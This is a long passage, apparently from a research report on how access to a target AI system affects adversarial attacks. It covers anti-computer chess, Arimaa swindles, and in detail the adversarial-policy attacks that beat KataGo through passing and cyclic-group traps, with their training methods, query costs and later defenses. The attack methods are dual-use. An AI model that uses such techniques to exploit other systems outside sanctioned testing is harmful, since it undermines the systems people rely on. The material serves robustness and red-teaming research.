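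The program won the second half 3–1. Kramnik lost game 5 by blundering a piece and game 6 after a risky sacrifice, then drew the last two. Kohlmeyer blames fatigue and the heat, but also reports that ChessBase's team adjusted the program during the rest days and that the early queen exchanges stopped. The team could have prevented the exchanges just by choosing different lines from the opening book. If so, Kramnik's preparation became less useful even though the engine, which calculated the moves, stayed the same.

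Kramnik had even better access in 2006. The match began on 25 November, and the rules that Chess Daily News (2006) published required ChessBase to supply the final match version of its program by 1 October. After that, the company could fix crashes or obvious positional errors but not add chess knowledge, and it guaranteed that the program's general style and tactical strength would stay the same. Kramnik's team could also copy the engine from the tournament machine at any stage of the match.

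During each game, Kramnik could see the program's opening book while it was playing stored moves, including how heavily each move was weighted. Afterward his team received a printout of the program's evaluations, search depth, expected moves and thinking time. These internal results amount to gray-box access. The rules also helped him in other ways, such as letting him adjourn a game after 56 moves and continue on the next rest day.

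Kramnik still lost to Deep Fritz. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records a score of 4–2 to the program. Kramnik drew four games and lost two, one of them by overlooking a checkmate in one move.

### Did access make the difference?

The player with the most access had the worst score of the four. Access may still have helped Kramnik in 2006, since he might have lost by more without it, but the program had improved in the four years since their first match. Kramnik writes in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that beating a top program was already difficult by 2006 and had become impossible by about 2010.

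The comparison between Kasparov and Kramnik is also complicated by differences in the programs' strength. Before his first match, Kramnik used Fritz on a laptop to analyze the 1997 Deep Blue games. He found that where deep calculation mattered, Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten, and that its positional choices were usually slightly better. If he was right, he drew with a stronger program than the one that had beaten Kasparov, and his copy of it may have helped him more than the scores suggest. But that conclusion relies on one player's judgement of two programs that never played each other.

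Faster hardware seems a less likely explanation for Kasparov's worse result in 1997. Campbell and colleagues put the 1996 machine's speed at 50 to 100 million positions per second. The 1997 machine averaged 126 million in searches longer than a minute. If each extra ply takes √35 (about six) times as much work, this increase would deepen a plain search by at most about half a ply. The redesigned evaluation function probably mattered more, and Schaeffer and Plaat also thought Deep Blue had made its biggest advances in evaluation.

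A single mistake may have changed the outcome in two of the matches. If the other results had stayed the same, Kasparov would have tied the 1997 match 3–3 had he claimed his draw in game 2, and Kramnik would have won the 2002 match 4½–3½ had he drawn game 5. Neither mistake is much evidence of how well the player knew the program.

The samples are also tiny. Kasparov won four games, drew five and lost three across his two matches with Deep Blue, in 1996 and 1997. If those had been his odds in every game, his scores in the two six-game matches would still have differed by at least a point and a half, as they did, about a third of the time. If access added a tenth of a point per game, researchers would need roughly 225 games with it and 225 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the 95% confidence level.

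The scores therefore don't show whether access helped a lot, a little or not at all. The course of the games is more informative. Kasparov's general strategy stopped working after IBM changed the machine, while Kramnik, who had a copy of the program, kept reaching the positions he wanted until its openings changed.

### The Arimaa Challenge

Arimaa provides a longer series of contests. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented the game in 2002 to be playable with a chess set but difficult for computers. Strong pieces can push or pull weaker ones, and a player wins by getting a rabbit, the weakest piece, to the far side of the board. Each turn consists of up to four steps, which allows about 17,000 possible moves, so programs cannot look many turns ahead.

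From 2004, the Arimaa Challenge offered at least $10,000 for a program that could run on an ordinary computer and defeat three selected human players. The terms gave people unusually good chances to study the programs. To qualify in 2004, a program had to play at least 20 rated games, including at least six against people. Under the 2005 rules, the programs would go into a public game room after the match, where people could practise against them before the next year's contest.

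In 2015 the Arimaa computer championship selected two programs to compete for a place in the Arimaa Challenge, a match against human players. Both programs then played screening games against people to decide which would advance. The human defenders could therefore face a program that others had already tested, rather than one its developers had kept secret, as IBM did with Deep Blue.

Humans won the Arimaa Challenge every year through 2014. The scores on the Arimaa website add up to 82 human wins in 97 games. In 2015 a program named SHARP won the screening games 28–2 and then the Challenge 7–2, the same score by which humans had won the year before.

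Its programmer was David Wu, who later created KataGo. Wu (2015), in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, reports that SHARP's rating on the Arimaa site rose from 2172 in 2014 to 2487 in 2015 at the slower time control. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a rating advantage of d points should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so the new version would be expected to score about 86% against the old one. Practice against a version from the previous year may therefore have been a poor guide. In Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile* (2015), Wu attributed the result partly to luck and partly to an experiment that produced a huge improvement that year.

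People did slightly better in the Challenge match than in the screening, but this is weak evidence that they had learned from the earlier games. SHARP lost four of its 39 games. If those losses were spread at random, at least two would fall among the nine Challenge games about 22% of the time. The three people chosen to defend the Challenge may also have been stronger than the screening players.

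### Swindling an Arimaa program

Human players did find one clear blind spot in Arimaa programs, including older versions of SHARP. When they were losing badly, they could sometimes give up a lot of material to start an attack near the goal, a tactic Wu calls a swindle. The programs usually took the pieces. Arimaa pieces move slowly, so capturing them on one side of the board often didn't affect a fight in the opposite corner, and the player with fewer pieces could win.

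The fault came from how the programs added up their scores. A goal threat was one term in the total, so a big enough gain in material could outweigh it. But an attack that may soon end the game makes everything else matter less.

Wu changed the calculation accordingly. Let g and s be the estimated chances that the two players, Gold and Silver, win or turn the game around through their immediate goal threats, and let p be Gold's chance of winning if the game lasts longer. SHARP now evaluates a position by Gold's total chance of winning:

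g + p × (1 − g − s)

Suppose SHARP is playing Gold, is well ahead and has no immediate goal threats, so g = 0. A safe move leaves p = 0.95 and s = 0.02, for a total of 0.93. Capturing another piece raises p to 0.97 but lets Silver start an attack with s = 0.20, for a total of 0.78. The old method could select the capture because of the extra material, while the new one selects the safe move.

The swindle resembles the positional sacrifices of anti-computer chess and gives an attacker the same advantage. A person who understands why it works can try it against any program that adds up scores in the same way, without finding an exact sequence of moves. People could discover it by playing, because losing positions come up often and a player who is about to lose risks little by trying a sacrifice.

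Wu also found errors of judgement by letting SHARP search only four steps ahead, so that it essentially chose whichever move its evaluation function rated highest. This often exposed strange preferences that deeper searches would have hidden. An adversary can run the same test with a copy of a program and control over its search depth, but not with only its tournament games.

The change against swindles gained only about 15 Elo points, equivalent to a score of about 52%, when SHARP played older versions of itself. Another change, which improved how SHARP matched its pieces against weaker enemy pieces, gained nearly 80. But self-play probably understates the value of protecting against swindles, because the older versions also overvalued material and would seldom have given it up to start the kind of attack that human players used. Wu would have preferred to test SHARP against other strong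 opponents too, but no other available program was strong enough.

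## How querying a copy of KataGo exposed a flaw that public games had not

KataGo, David Wu's Go engine, had been public for three years when Wang and colleagues attacked it in 2022. They found two flaws and knew of nobody who had exploited either one before. Anyone could download KataGo's source code, its weights and the networks from earlier stages of its training. Players on Go servers could also play the same unchanging bot repeatedly and adjust their approach each time. The team had no private information about KataGo. They trained a program solely to beat it by having the program play it tens of thousands of times.

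Public use had exposed other weaknesses. Go programs misread ladders, which are long chases where each side has only one sensible move and the outcome depends on stones at the far end of the board. They occasionally failed to see that a very large group was about to be captured, and they made mistakes in a few extremely complicated openings. Wu corrected these faults in KataGo by hand, giving the network extra calculated information or adding examples to its training. Beginners meet ladders in their first games, so users were likely to notice the problem. Groups of stones that form a large closed loop are very uncommon in normal play, and nobody had known that an opponent could create them at will and use them to win.

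The team got the idea for the project from an artificial position that one member, Michael Dennis, had built to confuse KataGo. The paper shows a hand-made position of this kind, in which Black can win simply by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the games as Black. This showed that the engine could fail at a task that is easy for people, though the position was not a blind spot because no real game would reach it.

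### Go and how KataGo chooses moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules in these experiments, each side then scores its stones plus the empty areas that border only its own stones. White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second.

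KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a policy, which is a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which is an estimate of the chance of winning. The engine can play straight from the policy, and Wang and colleagues put its strength in that mode at the level of a weak professional. Normally it also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each step of this exploration is a visit. The search repeatedly follows the move c that has the highest total of

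V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions already explored after c, P(c) is the policy's probability for c, n(c) is the number of visits to c, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and α is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favors plausible moves with relatively few visits.

Suppose α = 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a value of 0.60, a policy probability of 0.5 and 60 visits, for a total of 0.68. Move B has a lower value, 0.55, and a lower probability, 0.3, but it has had only 10 visits, which raises its total to 0.82, so the search visits B next. When the search ends, the engine usually plays the most-visited move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human once it has more than 128 visits per move.

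### Training against a frozen target

The attackers limited their program to gray-box access to a frozen target, although KataGo's weights were public. They started the program from random weights because they wanted it to explore for weaknesses, and one that started from a copy of KataGo might just have become a slightly stronger Go player. The attack network was also small and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's.

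The program then played many games against KataGo and learned from the results. It trained only on its own turns because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

KataGo's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense in self-play because the opponent is a copy of itself. The attack program's search used the formula above for its own moves, but at KataGo's turns it ran KataGo's network and sampled a move from the resulting policy.

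Suppose a trap wins the game if the opponent ignores it and loses if the opponent responds. A search that assumes the opponent will respond correctly gives the trap a win probability near zero. If KataGo's network ignores the trap 95% of the time, a search that samples the network's replies puts that probability at about 95%.

A program with random weights loses nearly every game against a strong engine, so it has few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum of increasingly difficult opponents. For the first attack, the program faced six KataGo networks in turn, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through the engine's training, and moved on when it won more than half its games. The second attack's curriculum had 28 stages. It started with a much weaker network, worked up to the strongest one, and then gradually raised that network's search from 1 visit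 per move to 131,072. KataGo's training method also helped, because it teaches a network to predict things like who will own each point at the end of the game, which a program can learn even from games it loses.

### The passing trick

The first attack program secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that these stones were dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules leave most such stones on the board, where they stop the surrounding empty points from counting for KataGo. KataGo therefore needed to capture them before the game ended, but it passed, the attack program passed too, and KataGo lost.

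In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and predicted a victory by about 135 points on average, when KataGo was one move from losing by about 86 points. The attack program's network predicted the outcome of these games almost perfectly, so a neural network could judge these positions. Wang and colleagues think KataGo misjudged them because they looked so unlike the games in its training.

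KataGo had trained on these rules, and the team had switched off the options that make it follow human conventions at the end of a game, which weakens the objection that it lost only on a technicality. A more serious limitation is that the trick worked only against a target using little or no search. The attacking program won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played straight from its policy and stopped winning once KataGo had 32 visits per move.

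The team then patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass until it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. They wanted to force their attacking program to learn a more interesting attack, according to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The patched engine was nearly as strong as the original, winning about 46% of games against it, and the passing program never beat the patched version.

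The patch created a new flaw. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave the area alone. The patch often barred the engine from passing, which forced it to make the losing move. A separate attack program, trained from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to create these standoffs, but it lost to unpatched KataGo.

### The cyclic attack

The team trained a new program from random weights against the patched engine, and the program found a different weakness, which KataGo also had without the patch. The program places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a closed loop of stones. The program then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures all of it at once.

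An expert on the team analyzed one typical game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10, because the attack program had opened badly. The program began building the inner group at move 20 and started surrounding KataGo's stones at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its loop with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, and by the time it lost the stones it was too far behind to recover.

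Wu suspects that the network passes information around the loop without detecting that it has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. Wu pointed out in the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large loop and consistently fails when there is one. Wang and colleagues found further support by changing the color of a single stone to break a loop. In one such position, the change affected neither the winner nor the best next moves, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two versions very differently.

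After about 220 million training steps, the attacking program was beating KataGo when it played without search. It did so by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not loops. That method almost never worked when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. Capturing loops became the program's main method at around 270 million steps, but it did not start to beat a KataGo that searched deeply until near 500 million.

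By then the program had learned to set traps that took more moves to complete. In the games it won against KataGo with moderate search, an average of 6.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to escape and the capture. When KataGo had ten million visits per move, the average was 8.4. Chess players once used much the same method against programs, choosing long plans whose payoff lay beyond the depth of the search. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

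### Costs and results

The table compares the two attacks. Except where it says otherwise, the win rates are for games against the unpatched engine.

| | Passing attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | About 92,000 | About 1.01 million |
| Computing time (V100 GPU-days) | 20 | 2,223 |
| Share of KataGo's own training computation | 0.13% | 14% |
| Wins against KataGo without search | 99.9% | 100% |
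| Wins at 4,096 visits per move | None from 32 visits up | 97.3% |
| Wins at ten million visits per move | Not applicable | 72% of 50 games |

The second program trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo but used 14% as much computation. The difference comes mostly from the end of the curriculum, where the program's opponent used up to 131,072 visits per move and the team had to supply the computation for them.

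Most of the benefit came early. The program won 65% of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits after about 750 GPU-days, and 94% after 1,206. The remaining thousand GPU-days added less than two percentage points at that level of search.

The 72% figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only 50 games (95% confidence interval about 58% to 83%). But ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so deeper search is not a practical defense. The results also tended to be one-sided. In the eight games at this setting on the team's website, the program won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

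The program was still weak at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a LessWrong post about the attack, noticed that the program often reached a winning position and then made several blunders that should have lost the game. KataGo's network was unlikely to exploit those blunders, so the program had never learned that they were mistakes, as one would expect from training against a single frozen target.

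### What exact simulation added

By default, the attack program predicted KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy alone, which was accurate when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched, it often chose a better move than its policy suggested, so the predictions were too optimistic for the attacker. Wang and colleagues also built a version that simulated KataGo exactly by running KataGo's full search each time the attack program considered a KataGo reply.

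Using the passing attack against KataGo with 8 visits per move, the program won 88% of its games with exact simulation and 15% with the cruder prediction. The benefit of exact simulation mostly disappeared at 16 visits, where the program won 8% of its games with it.

Exact simulation did better because it predicted KataGo's replies more accurately, not because it used more computing. The team tested this by giving the program with the cruder prediction more visits of its own, and that program's results against KataGo with 8 visits did not improve.

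An earlier version of the cyclic attack showed the same pattern and won all its test games with exact simulation. The final version gained nothing from exact simulation when KataGo had up to 128 visits, the most the team could feasibly simulate in full games. It had trained extensively against a searching KataGo and had probably learned to set traps that worked with or without search.

Some evidence suggests that simulation would still help against deeper search. The final program lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those losses it had earlier held a winning position. The team returned to the five positions and simulated part of KataGo's search. With 10 simulated visits, the program found the right move in two of them. With 10,000 it found four, and with 100,000 all five. If it had won all five games, its win rate would have risen from 82% to 92%.

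These experiments measure how much an accurate model of the target helps an attacker, which is not quite the same as how much access helps. The program had the same gray-box access in both conditions but used more of it in one. Measuring the effect of access would require a condition without it.

### Doing without gray-box access

Every attack that Wang and colleagues trained used gray-box access. One way to train an attack without it would be to use the imitator they considered, a second network trained to predict KataGo's moves. If the imitator started from a copy of KataGo's network, the attack would require the weights. If it started from random weights, the attacker would only need to play against KataGo, but would probably need more data than the tens of millions of time steps that Bui and colleagues used.

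That number is large, but the cyclic attack had already generated more. At 200 moves per game, its million games contained about 100 million moves by KataGo, all usable for training an imitator. The 92,000 games of the passing attack contained only about 9 million. An imitator would also have been least accurate at the start, when accurate predictions would have helped the attack program most. It therefore seems possible that black-box access would have been enough to find the cyclic attack with more effort, but nobody has shown this.

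The search also used less access than the term "gray-box" suggests. It sampled one move at each of KataGo's turns, so it would have worked equally well with a service that accepted any position and returned a single move, without probabilities. If the service returned the moves that KataGo chose after searching, the attacker would even get predictions as good as those from exact simulation.

The number of requests would be the main obstacle. The attack program made up to 600 visits for each of its moves. If half of those required a reply from KataGo, and the program made 100 moves per game, a million games would require about 30 billion replies. At a thousand requests per second, that would take almost a year. With a copy on its own computers, the team could make these requests without anyone noticing and pay only for hardware and electricity. For this attack, having a private copy probably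 mattered more than seeing the probabilities.

### Attackers that could only play

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which attackers learned from play alone. They faced simulated robots in four contests, including sumo wrestling and a game where a runner must get past a blocker. The attackers could play the frozen targets as often as they liked but could not see the targets' weights, internal activity or action probabilities. They had no search and no model of the target, and learned by trial and error from a reward at the end of each game they won.

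In the blocking game, the attacker learned to fall to the ground in a contorted position without touching the runner, which then usually fell over. The attacker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent that tried to block. When Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it, so the attacker had evidently been winning through what the runner saw.

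Training the attacker took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the targets had used in their own training, and about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker needed feedback from its games to find strange behavior that worked, since opponents that moved at random or did not move at all won less than 1% of games in the blocking contest.

Black-box attacks did not always succeed. In sumo between humanoid robots, an attacker that falls over loses immediately, so the attackers learned to kneel in a stable position. This worked very well against one target, but against the other two the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. Attackers did badly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the four-legged targets were harder to confuse because the attacker controlled fewer of the numbers they observed. The position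 of a four-legged body takes 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid one.

Robots are probably easier targets than Go engines for an attacker with so little access. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker can often beat a robot by causing small changes in its behavior, since a slightly wrong step can make it fall. To beat a Go engine, an attacker must get it to choose an entirely different move, and usually has to set up the mistake many moves ahead.

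*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) more directly compared black-box attackers, which saw only the game, with attackers that also observed the target's internal state at every step. The attackers with more access did better early in training and also reached a higher level in the end, so the extra access did more than speed up their learning.

### The same approach against AlphaZero

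Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar method and used it on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go through self-play. Their attack program also sampled the target's policy while searching for a move. The target used 800 simulations (roughly equivalent to visits) per move.

The attack program played two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value network had learned. Without a curriculum, it won about 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. The version that lost more often was the stronger player, and won about three quarters of its games against the other. A developer who chose between them by their head-to-head results would have picked the one that was easier to exploit.

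Timbers and colleagues then trained the attack program with a curriculum, starting against AlphaZero with 1 simulation per move and increasing the number in steps to 800. They report that this raised its win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published graph less favorably, as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. On either reading, the curriculum helped a great deal, but it required control over how much AlphaZero searched. An attacker with a copy can reduce the search to almost nothing and raise it gradually, which isn't possible for someone who can only play the finished product at full strength.

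The attackers worked at the company that had built the target. Timbers and colleagues say that outsiders could attack a system with less access. If the system returns only an action, an attacker can train a network to imitate the system, or query the same position repeatedly to estimate the probability of each move. With a hundred queries per position, the attacker could estimate a true probability of 30% to within about nine percentage points at 95% confidence, but would need a hundred times as many queries overall. Timbers and colleagues suggest that limited access might make probing some systems unrealistic, in which case developers could give more weight to ordinary performance.

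### Access or search effort?

A skeptic could argue that the KataGo case has little to do with access. Every user who downloaded the engine had at least as much access as the attack program, yet for three years none of them is known to have found these flaws. The difference in 2022 was that Wang and colleagues ran an automated search. They conclude that learning-based attacks may be an important tool for uncovering hidden weaknesses.

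Access alone was not enough. A shortage of computing power does not explain the delay either, at least for the passing trick, which took 20 GPU-days, or about three weeks on a single card. Some versions of KataGo could be beaten without a trained attacker. Wang and colleagues wrote simple scripts that placed stones at random or around the edge of the board and passed if that would win. These beat an older KataGo network in every game when it played without search. The edge script also won 45% of its games as White against the strongest network without search. The team wrote the scripts after seeing how its attack program behaved; before that, hardly anyone had a reason to try such bad moves. All of the scripts failed once KataGo had a few visits per move, which is how most people would use it.

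KataGo's own training had not removed the flaw either, although it consisted of about 57 million games of self-play and used roughly seven times as much computing as the cyclic attack. In self-play, both sides have the same weakness, so even if a loop of stones appears, the opponent may miss the chance to capture it. The attack program had a separate network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses, so it could return to the same mistake until it could cause it reliably. The comparison is imperfect because KataGo was training to play well, not to find its own faults, but it suggests that computing power was much more useful for finding the flaw when the target was frozen.

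Public games would have been a poor substitute for querying a copy of KataGo, because they would have contained very few of its replies to an opponent building a loop.

Access and effort therefore seem to have worked together. In the earlier notation, S(a, b) was close to zero at small budgets b for every kind of access a, and differences between kinds of access could appear only once the search was large enough. To measure those differences, researchers would have to give the same attack program the same 2,223 GPU-days under four conditions: with public games alone, ordinary games against the full-strength engine, free choice of positions, and old versions and adjustable search as well. The published experiments on KataGo cover only the last. Once the search had succeeded, the access it depended on mattered much less, since people could learn the cyclic attack from the game records and use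 it against engines they had never been able to inspect.

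## What a published exploit gives attackers and defenders

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned the cyclic attack from the attack program's game records. He then played without computer help against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on the public Go server KGS. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. A professional given nine stones would beat virtually any opponent, human or machine.

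Fifteen games are a small sample (the 95% confidence interval for the win rate is about 68% to almost 100%), but a human would normally expect to lose nearly every game against such a bot. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source engine, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

Pelrine's results may overstate how much people can learn from game records alone, because he belonged to the team that developed the attack. But people outside the team have repeated the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is a closed program from Tencent, so the players who used the attack against it could not have inspected its weights.

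### From game records to a recipe

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post, reduces the attack to a few steps that human players can follow. The player lets the engine surround a small group, loosely surrounds the engine's stones that enclose it, and fills their liberties while the engine plays elsewhere.

With these instructions, a player can skip the demanding search for the attack but still needs skill at Go. Pelrine is a strong amateur, at roughly the level of an international master in chess, and the post warns readers that they probably couldn't beat KataGo themselves.

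One commenter objected that a person who uses the attack hasn't really beaten KataGo, since a program found it with a large computing budget. The post's author compared this to a chess player who prepares with an engine. It hardly matters to an attacker whether a person or a program found the exploit.

A description in words can also work against engines that the attack program rarely beats. The program won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, partly because it kept predicting their replies with KataGo's network. A person who understands the attack can watch how a new opponent responds and adjust. Pelrine's win against Leela Zero fits this explanation, although Wang and colleagues don't say how many games he needed.

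Exact move sequences are much less useful, because they stop working as soon as the engine chooses a different move. Go players had previously beaten bots by replaying the key parts of games the bots had lost. The research team wrote in the discussion under the post that, as far as they knew, the cyclic attack was the first exploit to beat top programs consistently without such replaying, even when the programs searched heavily.

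### Attacks that were harder to copy

Some later attacks were much harder for a person to use. Tseng and colleagues trained new attack programs against engines that already resisted the original attack, and Pelrine tried to copy them by hand. He played the first three attacks in the table against a KataGo version from December 2023, which was superhuman with as few as 64 visits per move. His last opponent was an engine the team built with a different kind of neural network.

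| Attack | Attack program's win rate | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | 91% at 512 visits | Won at 1 visit, failed at 256 and 512 |
| "Continuous" cyclic attack | 65% at 4,096 visits | Won at 512 visits after more than 20 attempts |
| "Big" cyclic attack | 56% at 65,536 visits, against a newer KataGo | Won at 4,096 visits on the third attempt |
| Cyclic attack on the new engine | 78% at 65,536 visits | Won at 65,536 visits |

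In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. It then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the move, so a group that KataGo had almost captured survives. The attack is easy to describe, and Pelrine could set up the right positions, but KataGo did not give the stones away at 256 and 512 visits.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, suggests why the part of the attack that people can describe isn't enough against an engine that searches. KataGo must rate taking the gift above moves elsewhere, but it must not search that area closely enough to detect the danger. The attack program can apparently balance KataGo's search across the whole board precisely enough to achieve this, but a person can't.

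The continuous attack (trained against an opponent that the team kept updating) also seems to depend on details that aren't obvious from the records. Pelrine reproduced the shapes, but KataGo kept detecting the threat until he won by disguising his last threat as an ordinary move with another purpose. The attack program does not seem to use this trick, so it may exploit something subtler that it learned from its gray-box access.

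The big attack was easier because it mainly requires making the loop larger. But Pelrine won his recorded games with the gift, continuous and big attacks in March, May and July 2024, so practice may explain part of the improvement. We also can't tell from one player's wins how often other people would win. And his failed attempts were a form of query access, since he could try an idea, see KataGo's reply and change his plan.

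### Retraining KataGo on the attack

David Wu used the same records to repair KataGo. In December 2022 he took positions from the attack program's games and spent several hours adding variations, such as the same loop with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions.

Wu wrote on LessWrong that vulnerable large loops probably arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Over the first two months, KataGo's judgment of many cyclic positions changed greatly. He took this as evidence that such positions had previously been too rare for KataGo to learn how to handle them.

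The repair took little computing. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used about 2,800 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2023. If the added games, 0.08% of the total, needed an average amount of computing, they took only about two GPU-days. Publishing the attack also brought Wu new training examples from the public, because online players found other kinds of loops. As Wu added these, the share rose to a few tenths of a percent, but even 0.3% would be only about eight GPU-days.

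The original attack program won all 50 games against the last network from before the change, with that network using 200 visits per move. Against a network from May 2023, it won none of 50 games at 32 visits and none of 400 at 1,600. It still won about 6% of games when KataGo played without search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attack program for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained versions of KataGo. The program's win rate recovered to 47% over 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured loops of stones, but in the published sample game the loop was in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

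Retraining the network had increased the compute needed to attack it. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that the attack program might need 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of its games against the new network. The program's extra training also lowered its win rate against the old network from 97% to 56%, so an attacker who expects to meet both versions may need to keep two attack programs.

A human player can learn the defense from one sentence: capture the small group inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop. Wu had to teach KataGo with examples, and the network didn't learn a rule that covered every variation.

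### Three defenses

Tseng and colleagues tested whether more training examples, repeated rounds of attack and defense, or a different network would close the gap. For each defense, the table compares attacks that existed before the defense was finished and attacks that the team trained afterward.

| Defense | Earlier attack's win rate | New attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
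| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Under 5% at 256 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on hand-made cyclic positions for a year. Researchers found the gift and continuous attacks against that version and told KataGo's developer, David Wu, who added examples of both to its training in February 2024. By May, the continuous attack's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift attack, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200.

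The team needed only another 293 GPU-days to train the big attack, which beat the May version. But they started from the program that Wang and colleagues had already retrained, which had taken 3,378 GPU-days in total. Someone without that program would probably have needed much more computing. A published attack program can therefore save a later attacker most of the computing, even if it no longer beats the current target.

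The team also started with the original 2022 KataGo network and, over nine rounds, alternated between training it against an attack program and training the attack program against the improved network. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The nine defensive rounds took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attacking rounds took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The final attacker still beat the final defender, and nobody trained a tenth defender against it.

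Each attacker used a somewhat different loop or arrangement of stones inside the loop. A person who could stop one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to stop them all, but KataGo had to learn the variations separately. The training also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. With equal search, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender.

These computing requirements complicate Tseng and colleagues' suggestion that the balance favors attackers. Defending against a known attack took much less computing power than finding a new one, but an attacker who moved last could still win. If a developer can keep retraining and attackers have little computing power, that difference may matter more than the fact that a new attack exists.

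KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer passed information only between nearby points on the board. Wu suspected that this was part of why they misjudged loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained an engine with a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly.

With 32,768 visits, the new engine played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attack won 2.5% of games against it without further training. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attack program won 78%, even when the engine used twice as many visits. *Vision transformer*, another page on the team's website, concludes that the convolutional design is not the root cause of the vulnerability.

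The comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for transformers, because the new engine had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with more than 21,000 for the 2022 KataGo network. However, the engine became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering as it improved. A convolutional engine that the team trained the same way was also highly vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think a likely cause is self-play, in which both sides share the same weaknesses.

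### What past versions of a target are worth

The final attacker in the nine-round experiment had trained against every version of the defended engine. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker against only the final version, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the engine and its earlier attackers. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, where the attacker trained against every version won 59%.

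The two attackers differed in training compute as well as in access to past versions, so the difference of 55 percentage points can't be attributed to access alone. The nine-round attacker had used 7,337 GPU-days in total, and the program trained against only the final version had used 1,401. More training for the second program might have narrowed the gap, although its progress had stalled by the end.

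The program had also started as an early copy of the original attack program, which had trained for 164 GPU-days to beat the 2022 network without search. The defended engine had started from that same 2022 network, so the attacker had benefited from access to the target's ancestor, even though it lacked the eight intermediate versions.

The team trained another program against the final engine from a stronger starting point, the finished cyclic attack. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. By contrast, the big attack, which the team trained against a single version of KataGo, still worked at 65,536 visits. It had started from a program that had already played against two earlier retrained versions, which may have helped.

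Control over the target's search can sometimes replace access to its past versions. In the early rounds, the team trained each attacker against partly trained copies of the next defender before training it against the finished one. In the fourth round, this practice took 420 GPU-days, and the attacker still did badly when the finished defender used 64 visits. The attacker made better progress when the team lowered the defender's search to 4 visits and raised it gradually. The team concluded that the partly trained copies had probably been unnecessary and stopped using them.

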